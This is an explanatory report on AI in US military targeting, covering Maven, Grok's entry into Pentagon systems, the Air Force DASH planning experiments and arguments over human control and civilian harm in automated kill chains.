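# Automated Kill Chains and Human Control: The Debate After Grok Entered Pentagon Systems

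## The kill chain, human control and Grok's arrival in the Pentagon

A kill chain is the series of steps by which a military force finds a target, decides to strike it, strikes it and checks the result. American officers' names for the steps go back to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then US Air Force chief of staff, who predicted that early in the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. The line became an unofficial Air Force slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and later gained the words "engage" and "assess".

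Software now does part of the work at each step of the kill chain, and in early 2026 a public argument began over how much this leaves for people to decide. In January the Pentagon announced that it would add Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its systems. On 28 February US forces opened a campaign of strikes on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, using AI-assisted targeting software. Much of the argument is imprecise because people use "AI in the kill chain" for a program that draws boxes on a video, a chatbot that drafts a plan and a drone that picks its own target, which raise quite different problems.

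### One target, six steps

US doctrine divides targeting by the time available. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff have time to write into a plan or into the daily order that assigns aircraft to missions, and dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for that. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out the six steps for dynamic targeting and gives their nickname as the "kill chain". The Department of Defense's manual for all the services, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses the same sequence.

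In a hypothetical case, a truck carrying a ballistic missile leaves a warehouse on the edge of a town at dawn. The day's plan does not include it, and it will be under cover again within the hour. The software in this example is the Maven Smart System, a targeting program from Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how the program works.

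The *find* step begins before the truck moves. Commanders have set priorities, such as ranking missile launchers above supply lorries, and intelligence staff have planned which areas the drones and satellites should watch. When a drone films the truck, a computer-vision model (software that recognises objects in images) can detect it and draw a yellow box round it on an analyst's screen. The analyst accepts or rejects the label. Software does most of the searching because no staff could look at every image. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the firm's images.

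The truck is still only a candidate. To *fix* it, the staff must confirm that it is a missile launcher and establish exactly where it is. They may take a second drone off another job to get a better look, a decision that sometimes goes up to the air commander. Software can combine video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The Air Force manual treats positive identification as crucial to a valid target and lists methods ranging from visual recognition to electronic identification systems. A person who identifies the truck may therefore be judging evidence from a machine more than the truck itself.

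Next the sensors have to *track* the truck as it drives. Software can follow it, while people decide which sensors stay on it and what goes unwatched as a result. If the truck vanishes under a motorway bridge, the staff have to fix its position again, and perhaps find it again first. They can also play the recordings backwards to trace the truck to the depot it came from, which may be the better target.

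The formal decision comes in the step that doctrine calls *target*. The staff decide what effect they want and which weapon could produce it. They estimate the harm to civilians and their property. They check the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders that say when US forces may fight and within what limits) and the list of places that nobody may strike. Military lawyers advise on the law. Maven can propose and rank the aircraft within reach, and lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The staff then obtain approval to attack from whoever holds that authority. The manual recommends delegating it to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operators. It notes that this can be the longest of the six steps because it has so many requirements.

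In the *engage* step, someone confirms that the truck is hostile and sends the order to the weapon's operator, who has to receive and understand it. A Maven user can issue that order from the same program that showed the yellow box. In the *assess* step, a drone films the wreck. Analysts compare the footage with the intended effect and may recommend a second strike.

Real operations are less orderly. Under the manual, staff are expected to run steps in parallel, since a fleeting target may leave them only minutes. The manual also describes a shortcut that doesn't depend on recent AI. If the armed drone that spots the truck can also hit it, finding and fixing nearly merge, and the strike may go ahead without a lengthy approval process. The amount of human checking in a kill chain already varied a good deal before language models were involved.

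Software has reduced the number of people needed for targeting. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. In those exercises, which involved no enemy fire, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Pentagon also wants to move beyond single kill chains to a "kill web", in which software links many sensors and weapons so that any sensor can pass a target to any weapon.

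### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the "loop" of decisions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the academic terms to the Pentagon's own categories and gives examples.

| Place of the person | What the person does | Nearest Pentagon category | Example |
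|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each strike before it happens | Semi-autonomous weapon | Altius drones, as the head of their maker, Anduril, described their use in 2023 |
| On the loop | Watches a system that acts by itself, and can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon | The same Altius drones, as Anduril has marketed them |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and takes no further part | Autonomous weapon | Israel's Harpy, which has been able to hunt enemy radars since the early 1990s |

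The Altius appears twice because the same hardware can be used under different orders and settings. A military that keeps its drone operators in the loop today could move them onto the loop without buying anything new.

The match in the first row is also less exact than it looks. The Pentagon counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person has selected an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against such a formation 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. If it does, the strike is rather different from the one the person approved.

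US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although Pentagon officials and foreign leaders have often said it does. The relevant policy, Directive 3000.09, asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the US government has deliberately left open to interpretation.

All these categories describe weapons. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Maven, by contrast, is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans but does not fire weapons. Just Security finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall under the Pentagon's definitions.

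Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal planner of the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it when he spoke to Task & Purpose for *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. The distinction works well for a drone that fires by itself, but the strike on the truck is harder to classify. An officer approved it, so in Deptula's terms AI only supported the kill chain. Yet before the officer looked, software had picked out the truck, assembled the evidence about it and ranked the ways to destroy it.

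Grok, like Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text that answers questions and drafts documents. It is not a weapon or a targeting system. The yellow box round the truck comes from a different kind of model, often trained on military imagery for that single job. A language model enters the kill chain only when someone connects it to the data and tools of a decision-support system. It can then take questions in plain English, suggest what an enemy intends, propose courses of action, and look for patterns across thousands of detections by the vision models. CSIS takes this list largely from Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An unnamed official of the same agency credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer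 vision, but one anonymous remark is weak evidence for such a large gain.

### What Maven is

The name Maven covers both a programme and a product, and news reports seldom say which they mean. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google worked on it at first but withdrew in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir became the main industrial partner. The Maven Smart System, the programme's best-known product, is a live map that combines data from many sensors, tracks targets and matches them with weapons. Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field) uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own stable funding. The Pentagon's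 AI chief told Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that by September it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Smart System's language-model functions run through a separate layer of Palantir software, which can take models from different suppliers and used Claude until 2026.

### Grok's path into two separate systems

The Pentagon uses commercial language models for both unclassified and classified work. GenAI.mil is a web portal for unclassified work by the department's staff of more than three million. Maven's language models run on the classified networks, which carry intelligence and are used to plan and run operations. "Impact Levels" for cloud services mark the boundary. Level 5 is the highest for unclassified material, including sensitive unpublished documents, while Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks. Approval for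 the portal does not allow a model to run on the classified networks.

Grok's entry into the Pentagon began with a contract announced on 14 July 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Grok's developer, though the amount the department actually spends can be much smaller. The awards were for "agentic AI workflows", in which models carry a task through several steps on their own. Breaking Defense (2025) described this as the office's move beyond generative AI, which mostly produces text and images on request. The announcement gave no date for putting Grok on any network.

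The GenAI.mil portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its only model. On 22 December the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, signed an agreement to add xAI's models. The department's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* gave early 2026 as the target for adding them at Impact Level 5, with access to live material from Musk's social network X. eWeek's *US Department of War Expands GenAI.mil Platform With xAI Partnership* (2025) reported that xAI had broader plans, which included "mission systems" as well as office software, and was preparing models for more sensitive operational work. The agreement itself concerned the unclassified portal.

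On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a new AI strategy in a speech at SpaceX's base in Texas. According to the Department of War's transcript, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he promised that Grok would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month" and that the department would "very soon" have the world's leading AI models on all its networks, unclassified and classified. He gave no date for the second promise and did not name the models.

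Some reports conflated the two. IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* said Grok and Gemini would go onto all classified and unclassified military networks that same month. *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, carried by Michigan Public, was closer to the speech, though its phrase "inside the Pentagon network" could mean either system. The outcry was over sexualised deepfake images that Grok had generated on X without the consent of the people shown. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

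Grok had not arrived on the portal by the end of January. On 23 February a defense official confirmed to Axios that xAI had signed an agreement to let the Pentagon use Grok in classified systems, where Claude had been the only model available. According to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, xAI agreed to the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard, under which a supplier sets no limits beyond the law. Anthropic was refusing that standard at the time. Axios added that it was unclear whether xAI could fully replace Claude, or how long this would take.

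The same Axios article listed Grok among the models already available in the military's unclassified systems, but Grok was not yet on GenAI.mil. Either some staff could reach it by another unclassified route, or Axios had mistaken the January announcement for a launch.

On 1 May the department published a wider set of agreements for Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including SpaceX but not xAI. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes that Musk had merged the two firms by then. The department's release describes what the companies "will provide", so it too is evidence of a commitment, not of a working system.

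Dawn's *Musk's Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals* reports that in June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that Grok was already in use within Project Maven, the military's main targeting programme. The office portal did not yet have Grok, although the first agreement covered it and Hegseth had promised it by a specific date.

Grok reached the portal on 31 August, seven months late, as Starshield AI's Grok for Government. The Department of War gave market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management as examples of its uses, both far removed from selecting targets. The release also reports 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil, but that figure dates from launch day, so it doesn't measure use of Grok. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* reports that ChatGPT joined on the same day. Officials had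 also promised Claude for the portal, but it stayed out because of the dispute over Anthropic's limits.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports two remarks from September that show how much the two systems still differ. An official with access to GenAI.mil complained that it offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an email inbox, and that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. On the classified side, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that Maven's users found Grok "way faster" than either Claude or ChatGPT. Michael had every reason to praise the change, and he did not specify how the work was divided between Grok and ChatGPT. But his account agrees with Stanley's sworn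 statement that people in the targeting programme were using Grok, which no announcement or contract could establish.

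## The forecast that machines will plan and people will approve

Emil Michael praised Grok for being fast. A common forecast about AI in war is that software will draw up the plans and people will approve them, and the main reason people give is also speed. Oliver Moody reported on this forecast for The Times of London in early February 2026. His main points are known through a summary by the financial blog ZeroHedge, *AI ‘Kill Chains’ And Rise Of Skynet-Like Weapons Offer Glimpse Of 2030s Battlefield* (2026). ZeroHedge published it on 7 February, sixteen days before xAI's agreement on classified systems became public, so the forecast was not a response to it.

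Moody's sources, who included dozens of current and former Western officers, arms-industry staff and analysts, described an "intelligent kill web" with a commander, analyst or soldier at its centre. In this web, sensors and weapons pass data to one another faster than anyone can think, while the person at the centre watches the data arrive. An insider at a European arms manufacturer compared the change to the introduction of electricity and asked how much control commanders would keep.

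The summary's examples are more modest. The French army added real-time AI analysis to its command software, a US Army division tested a new command system, and the US Air Force compared AI planners with human ones. In each case the software sorts information, assesses targets or proposes plans, and no weapon fires by itself. ZeroHedge's own conclusion that autonomous kill chains have "already arrived" goes well beyond these examples.

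### The case for speed

Armies wanted a faster kill chain long before they had AI. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, place the war with Iran in a long history of military technologies that put speed first. The newer claim is that people have become the slowest part of the chain. In its supporters' terms, the argument runs like this:

1. When two forces have similar weapons, the one that issues its orders faster wins.
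2. Sensors and data links now deliver information in seconds, so the slowest steps are the ones that people carry out.
3. Software can draw up a workable plan in a fraction of the time that a human staff needs.
4. Opponents will use such software even if we hold back.
5. A force that means to win must therefore leave the planning to software and keep its people for approving the plans.

Yvan Gouriou, a retired French general who advises the software firm Systematic Defence, told The Times that an army must collect and process information and then "write and disseminate your order faster than your opponent". The idea goes back at least to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET),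 says militaries now presume that AI will make that loop faster and better.

Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 warned that the country's competitors were unlikely to keep to common ethical standards for AI. The Conversation's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military* (2025) accepted that this might be true, but said it was no reason for Britain to lower its own standards.

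On 3 February 2026 two witnesses made much of the same case to British MPs, in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026). Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, expected large crewed platforms to give way to a network in which "the thinking glue is somewhere in that cloud making the decisions". He said AI would make things happen very quickly, while Britain's legal codes promise that there will always be a "man in the loop". He wanted people to think that promise through on moral grounds, as the defence official Michael Quinlan had once done for nuclear deterrence, but he did not ask MPs to drop the promise.

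Keith Dear, who founded the AI forecasting company Cassi, thought that AI would overtake people in judgement too. He told the committee that in 2025 AI could complete tasks that take a person an hour, and that the length of those tasks was doubling every four months. At that rate, it would take less than four years for one hour to double eleven times to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. This fits his forecast of 2029. But his figures are based on a 50 per cent success rate, far below the reliability a commander would need to approve a plan with little checking.

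Much of Dear's evidence concerned the speed of procurement. He contrasted the two years Britain allows for signing a major defence contract with the US aim of fielding the latest AI models within 30 days. A country can buy software quickly and still use it slowly, so this is a better argument for faster procurement than for faster strikes.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, goes further, arguing in remarks quoted by The Canary that people will be too slow to make each decision themselves once fighting starts. They would stay on the loop, setting the limits of a mission and supervising it, and in that sense keep "moral control". Omand also thinks that relying on people when decisions must be made in seconds could cause more civilian harm than relying on machines. Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars, replies that AI only processes data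 and cannot make a judgement. Experiments could in principle test Omand's claim about civilian harm, but the published trials of AI planning have not measured it.

Omand's version shows a problem with the forecast. If people are too slow to make plans, they may well be too slow to approve them, and the argument from speed doesn't explain why machines should take over planning but not approval. Writers for War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, expect people in machine-speed systems to become bottlenecks and to cope by bundling decisions together. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, considers a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI-written recommendation. Its author finds that published Australian doctrine has yet to set a standard for judging that commander. In Britain, some officials want human involvement to become optional,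 according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Lethal strikes without human approval* (2026). Human approval may last, but law, policy or caution would have to preserve it against the demand for speed.

### The Air Force experiments

The most detailed public evidence that software can plan better than people comes from the US Air Force. In 2025 it began a series of experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams spend about two weeks building a tool for one part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during a fight. Crews then work through simulated combat with and without the tool. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and each of the 2025 experiments covered a single function.

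DASH 1, in April 2025, was about working out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a delivery of supplies, are possible, permissible and desirable when something turns up on the battlefield. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers, who went through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the service's own account, reports that the software dealt with more than twice as many problems as people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with about the same error rate. Because the run with the software came second, practice may explain part of the gain.

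In July, DASH 2 focused on choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. In the missile truck example, this is the step where Maven ranks the aircraft within reach. One airman told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without the new tools. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that with the tools, recommendations arrived in under ten seconds, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour.

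Estimates of how much faster this made the work differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the experiments, put the gain at sixteen-fold. Major General Robert Claude said that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. Comparing the total times instead gives a factor of 120. The 400-fold figure is the least useful of the three because it gives weight to extra plans that nobody may need.

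The Air Force reported that the software in DASH 2 was about as accurate as people, but Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both can be true, because people make mistakes too. The software's mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and catching them takes more expertise than catching absurd ones. Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

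That check is difficult, because 6,000 solutions to 20 problems means 300 for each problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time, though a single correction to its algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be faulty, and at 90 per cent, 30 would be. Because the tools rank their options so that nobody has to read them all, the ranking largely determines what the person gets to approve.

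In DASH 3, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel devised complete courses of action, as did software tools built by six companies and the Air Force's own programmers. They planned airstrikes, found new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged, and worked out how to protect a Navy vessel adrift without power. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were workable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were workable, according to Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

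This compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. Henley does not give the tools' average or the number of participants. Ohlund added several cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the crews' normal training and gave them an hour to solve the problems under stress. Most participants knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare in the scenario. One had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing papers, including tables of weapon performance, which people tended to forget under pressure but the best software retained.

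The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff would handle a familiar problem. It may be more relevant to the first night of a war that nobody had prepared for, when the speed argument is most persuasive.

The 97 per cent score should be interpreted at least as cautiously. The company behind that tool had first converted all the spreadsheets and written guidance into a form its software could use, and the data were unclassified stand-ins. The simulator could not fully include weather, so human controllers announced its effects, for example by closing an airfield. The high score is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed the kind of weather mistake that Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that devising courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a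 force can carry out.

Preparing the data could be the hardest part to repeat in a real headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco looked at two other military tasks, ammunition resupply and daily air mission planning, and found that getting access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Individual units hold much of the information, often in PowerPoint slides or their own spreadsheets. A tool that plans in under a minute loses most of its advantage if someone has to spend hours cleaning its data first.

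The Air Force has since combined the tools, passing each problem through three of them in turn in a May 2026 experiment. The first proposed possible actions, the second ranked the weapons, and the third added whatever support the chosen weapon needed. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission dominance*, Henley reports Captain Adam Sochia as saying that a single tasking used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. This is one officer's experience, but Ohlund told DefenseScoop for *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management experiment* that early trends also pointed to faster decisions, though staff were still analysing the data.

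Linking tools can also compound their mistakes. If three linked tools were each right nine times out of ten, and their errors were independent and nobody caught them, about 73 per cent of the finished plans would be sound. The Air Force has not published an error rate for the combined system.

The next experiment, in July, moved towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", as Ohlund put it in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH experiment*. Henley gives no figures for speed or quality. A score for workable plans would be less informative in such cases anyway, because two workable plans can differ greatly in how risky they are and whom they endanger.

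### Twenty people and two thousand

The comparison between 20 people using Maven and 2,000 people in 2003 is about staff numbers more than speed, but writers often use it to make the same point. It comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* is about these exercises. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. They date the 20-person result to 2022, whereas CSIS links it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

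Short versions of the claim often leave out that this was an exercise, though the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, does mention it. Networks, sensors and ordinary software also improved in the roughly two decades between the two cells, so AI cannot account for the whole difference. It is also unclear whether the two cells did the same mix of work. The corps' process centres on artillery and missiles, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider much simpler to plan for than aircraft.

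Even so, a saving of that size is hard to dismiss. Decision-support software can combine scattered reports, fill in standard messages and save staff from typing the same information into several systems. Large headquarters employ many people for this work, and cutting it need not take any judgement away from a commander. But if a hundredth of the staff handles the same number of targets, each person is responsible for a hundred times as many. Human control depends more on how closely those 20 people could examine each target than on how many colleagues they replaced, and the comparison includes no error rate that would help to assess this.

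### Army prototypes and Project Asgard

Less evidence has been published about ground forces. The US Army's 4th Infantry Division has held exercises in Colorado with a prototype of the Army's next command system, a project led by the defence company Anduril with software from Palantir and Microsoft. According to ZeroHedge's summary of The Times, an AI "lattice" detected, labelled and assessed targets during the exercises. That covers more of the kill chain than DASH did, since it includes finding the target, but the summary gives no figures for speed or mistakes.

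Britain's counterpart is Project Asgard, an army programme that uses AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and striking it. An anonymous blog article, *Project Asgard*, quotes General Walker, the head of the British Army, as saying of its effect, "What took hours, now takes minutes". The quotation comes without a description of the task, the number of targets or the share that the system identified correctly. This is the army's own view of what it has achieved, and is much weaker evidence than the Air Force's results.

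The wider British plan was also running late when Dear spoke to MPs, and Britain is still some way from having a commander at the centre of an intelligent web. The Strategic Defence Review had called for a "digital targeting web", Britain's version of the kill web, with a basic working version by 2026 or 2027. Dear said that delays to the defence investment plan had led officials to pause a meeting with industry, and that progress appeared to be stalling. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, described an older obstacle in the institute's *How the UK will fight wars in the age of ‘killer robots’* (2026). Some of the armed forces' essential programs are decades old and don't connect to each other, and the ministry has to modernise them before it can add AI. *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by October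 a new government had renewed its commitment to military AI.

### Whether faster planning makes for better strikes

The Air Force graded the plans in DASH 3 on whether they were "viable and tactically valid". A plan can pass that test if the aircraft have enough fuel, the weapon suits the target and the jamming starts on time, even if the strike would be unlawful or unwise. The experiments took some account of the law, as the tools in DASH 1 had to respect rules of engagement and the July 2026 scenario changed those rules partway through. But the published results do not include how often a military lawyer would have rejected the software's proposals, or how many civilians its plans would have put at risk compared with plans made by people.

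The experiments also took the target's identity largely for granted. In DASH 2, the software received an identified target and had to find a weapon for it. If the vehicle leaving the warehouse at dawn is a water tanker that an analyst has wrongly accepted as a missile launcher, every later step may still run perfectly. Faster steps leave less time for anyone to notice the mistake, which makes correct identification more important. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran, and according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026), one of them was a school in a building that had once been a military complex.

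The benefit of speed also depends on the target and the kind of war. DASH 3 suggests a saving of about 18 minutes per course of action. That could decide whether a strike on the missile truck is possible, because the truck will be under cover within the hour. It matters far less for a bridge or a factory, which can't move. The normal planning cycle for US air missions takes 72 hours, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten it greatly. They also point out that faster artillery targeting would make units run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too.

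Hew Strachan, a historian of war who appeared beside Stringer and Dear, reminded the committee that their discussion had assumed a major war between states. The country might face something else, such as terrorism, and preparing for the largest war can leave forces less able to deal with smaller ones. The claim that the faster side wins is strongest when both sides have missiles that can destroy each other's launchers, and weaker when one side already controls the air and has time for a second look.

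Faster planning could give people more control. If software prepares a plan in one minute instead of 19, the staff could spend the other 18 checking the target, asking a lawyer or comparing a second plan. This is the best reply to the fear that speed must push people out of the decision. It also fits the view of Ashley Nguyen, an Air Force lieutenant in DASH 3, who found some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point for her own work. The extra time would help only if the staff questioned the plan, since people tend to accept a machine's recommendation too readily.

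The Air Force has so far put more emphasis on volume. After DASH 2, Ohlund welcomed the prospect of commanders running several kill chains at once. In the May 2026 experiment, Sochia's team used the time it saved to complete five or six taskings instead of one. That left eight to twelve minutes for each, down from nearly an hour.

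## The warning that AI will direct strategy and weapons will act unsupervised

The forecast in The Times kept a person at the end of the kill chain. In the same month, the Spanish newspaper El Español published a commentary warning that AI would come to direct military strategy and that more powerful autonomous weapons would act without human supervision.

On 4 and 5 February, governments, companies, universities and civil-society groups met in A Coruña for the third world summit on responsible military AI. They were looking for principles that would keep the technology under human control, according to Revista Española de Defensa (2026), the Spanish defence ministry's magazine. In Washington the emphasis was on speed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) describes the six-page document that Hegseth launched in January, with seven projects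 meant to spread AI through the armed forces. UNDEF's *El Pentágono adopta el chatbot de inteligencia artificial Grok de Musk*, a report carried by Argentina's defence university, notes that officials had wanted rules for a technology that could serve mass surveillance, cyberattacks or even lethal autonomous devices.

The two warnings concern different technologies, but people often merge them. In March a column in El Periódico (2026), another Spanish newspaper, claimed that Claude had guided the missiles that killed Iran's supreme leader, and so the US had broken Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons without human supervision. But other accounts describe software that helped staff find and rank targets, which is decision support. If people then chose the targets and launched the missiles, no autonomous weapon was involved, however little time they had.

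### Strategy by way of the target list

Software could direct strategy without commanding anyone if it determined which options reach the commander and in what order. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, a piece for the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) argues that military competition increasingly centres on "control over the decision-space itself", meaning roughly the choices open to a commander and the time left to make them. On this view, whoever builds the program that lists the options has some influence over strategy, even if an officer always picks from the list.

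Summers (2026) makes the fullest version of the argument in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. Summers argues that older military technology made weapons faster or more accurate, but a person had already decided what to hit. Automated air defences come closest to an exception, but they work within narrow limits that people set beforehand. AI in targeting is new because it reaches a conclusion itself, faster than anyone can question it.

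British targeting doctrine divides that verdict between two advisers. A legal adviser says whether the force *could* strike the target within international law, and a policy adviser says whether it *should*. Summers asks readers to imagine a compound in a crowded area where intelligence has located a senior enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths. The identification is firm and a strike would be legal, but a policy adviser might still object. Elsewhere in the article, Summers notes that a lawful strike may enrage a third country whose support a peace settlement needs, split a coalition, or end the cooperation of local people who supply intelligence. No fixed rule settles such questions, so they are hard to write into software, and they are easy to skip when the next target is already on the screen.

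An officer who approves 500 strikes one at a time may not have decided to fight a campaign of 500 strikes. Each strike may be lawful and sensible, but together they may widen a war that the government meant to keep small. This risk grows with the number of strikes. Somebody has to judge their combined effect, and a program that presents targets one at a time doesn't prompt anyone to do so. Researchers have used wargames to test how language models behave as strategists, but this problem would arise even if every recommendation were sound.

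However, commanders set the priorities that Maven works from, and they can change them. Software that applies those priorities consistently may carry out a strategy more faithfully than tired staff would. But this requires commanders to revisit the priorities as the war changes and to know how the program weighs them against each other.

Summers thinks the West could lose the moral legitimacy that has held its alliance together for eighty years. A government under missile attack may discount that loss because it is hard to measure. The practical consequences are easier to recognise, since a partner that distrusts American targeting can withhold bases or intelligence. Summers does not want the armed forces to give up AI, and he accepts that they cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must stay human, and to use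 AI to improve oversight.

### How errors pass from stage to stage

A second criticism concerns the facts that reach the person who decides. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional strike through its stages. Airwars investigates civilian harm in war, and AI Now is an American research institute critical of the AI industry. In their story, an advanced army is watching a town across a border because enemy forces have launched attacks from the town.

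| Stage | What the software produces | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite search | Twelve sites with unusual activity, one of them a disused community centre | Track every phone that enters the centre |
| Intercepted text | A translation that contains the words "launching soon" | Trust it, since the analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the translator is away |
| Phone records | A match with a 30-year-old man called Christo | Ask whether he is an imminent threat |
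| Risk score | Seven out of ten, the threshold for counting someone as an enemy fighter | Confirm the score within three minutes, skipping some of the evidence |
| Drone video | Labels for large boxes and for four "military-aged males" loading trucks | Urgently recommend a strike before the trucks leave |

Christo's score draws on his contacts in the enemy force, six calls he made to its members, and three camera sightings of him near one of its bases. In a small town, a cousin or a delivery driver might have the same record. The score also draws on two Facebook posts that software translated and classified as possibly supporting the enemy, and the analyst has no time to check either step.

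The errors in Airwars' story are not independent, which makes it more troubling than a simple calculation of compound error would suggest. The doubtful translation triggers an emergency procedure that leaves the analyst three minutes, so anyone is less likely to question the translation. By the time the drone arrives, staff see the boxes as probable weapons, so the later evidence seems to confirm the earlier evidence but partly depends on it.

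Risk scores also wrongly flag more people as more people are scored, and these errors can outnumber the correct flags even when the system is usually right. Suppose a town of 10,000 residents includes 100 fighters, and a scoring system correctly flags 90 of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else, or 495 civilians. About 85 per cent of the 585 people flagged are then civilians, although the system is right about 95 per cent of the town. Further independent evidence could separate the fighters from the civilians, but a check that relies on the same phone records and translations would add much less.

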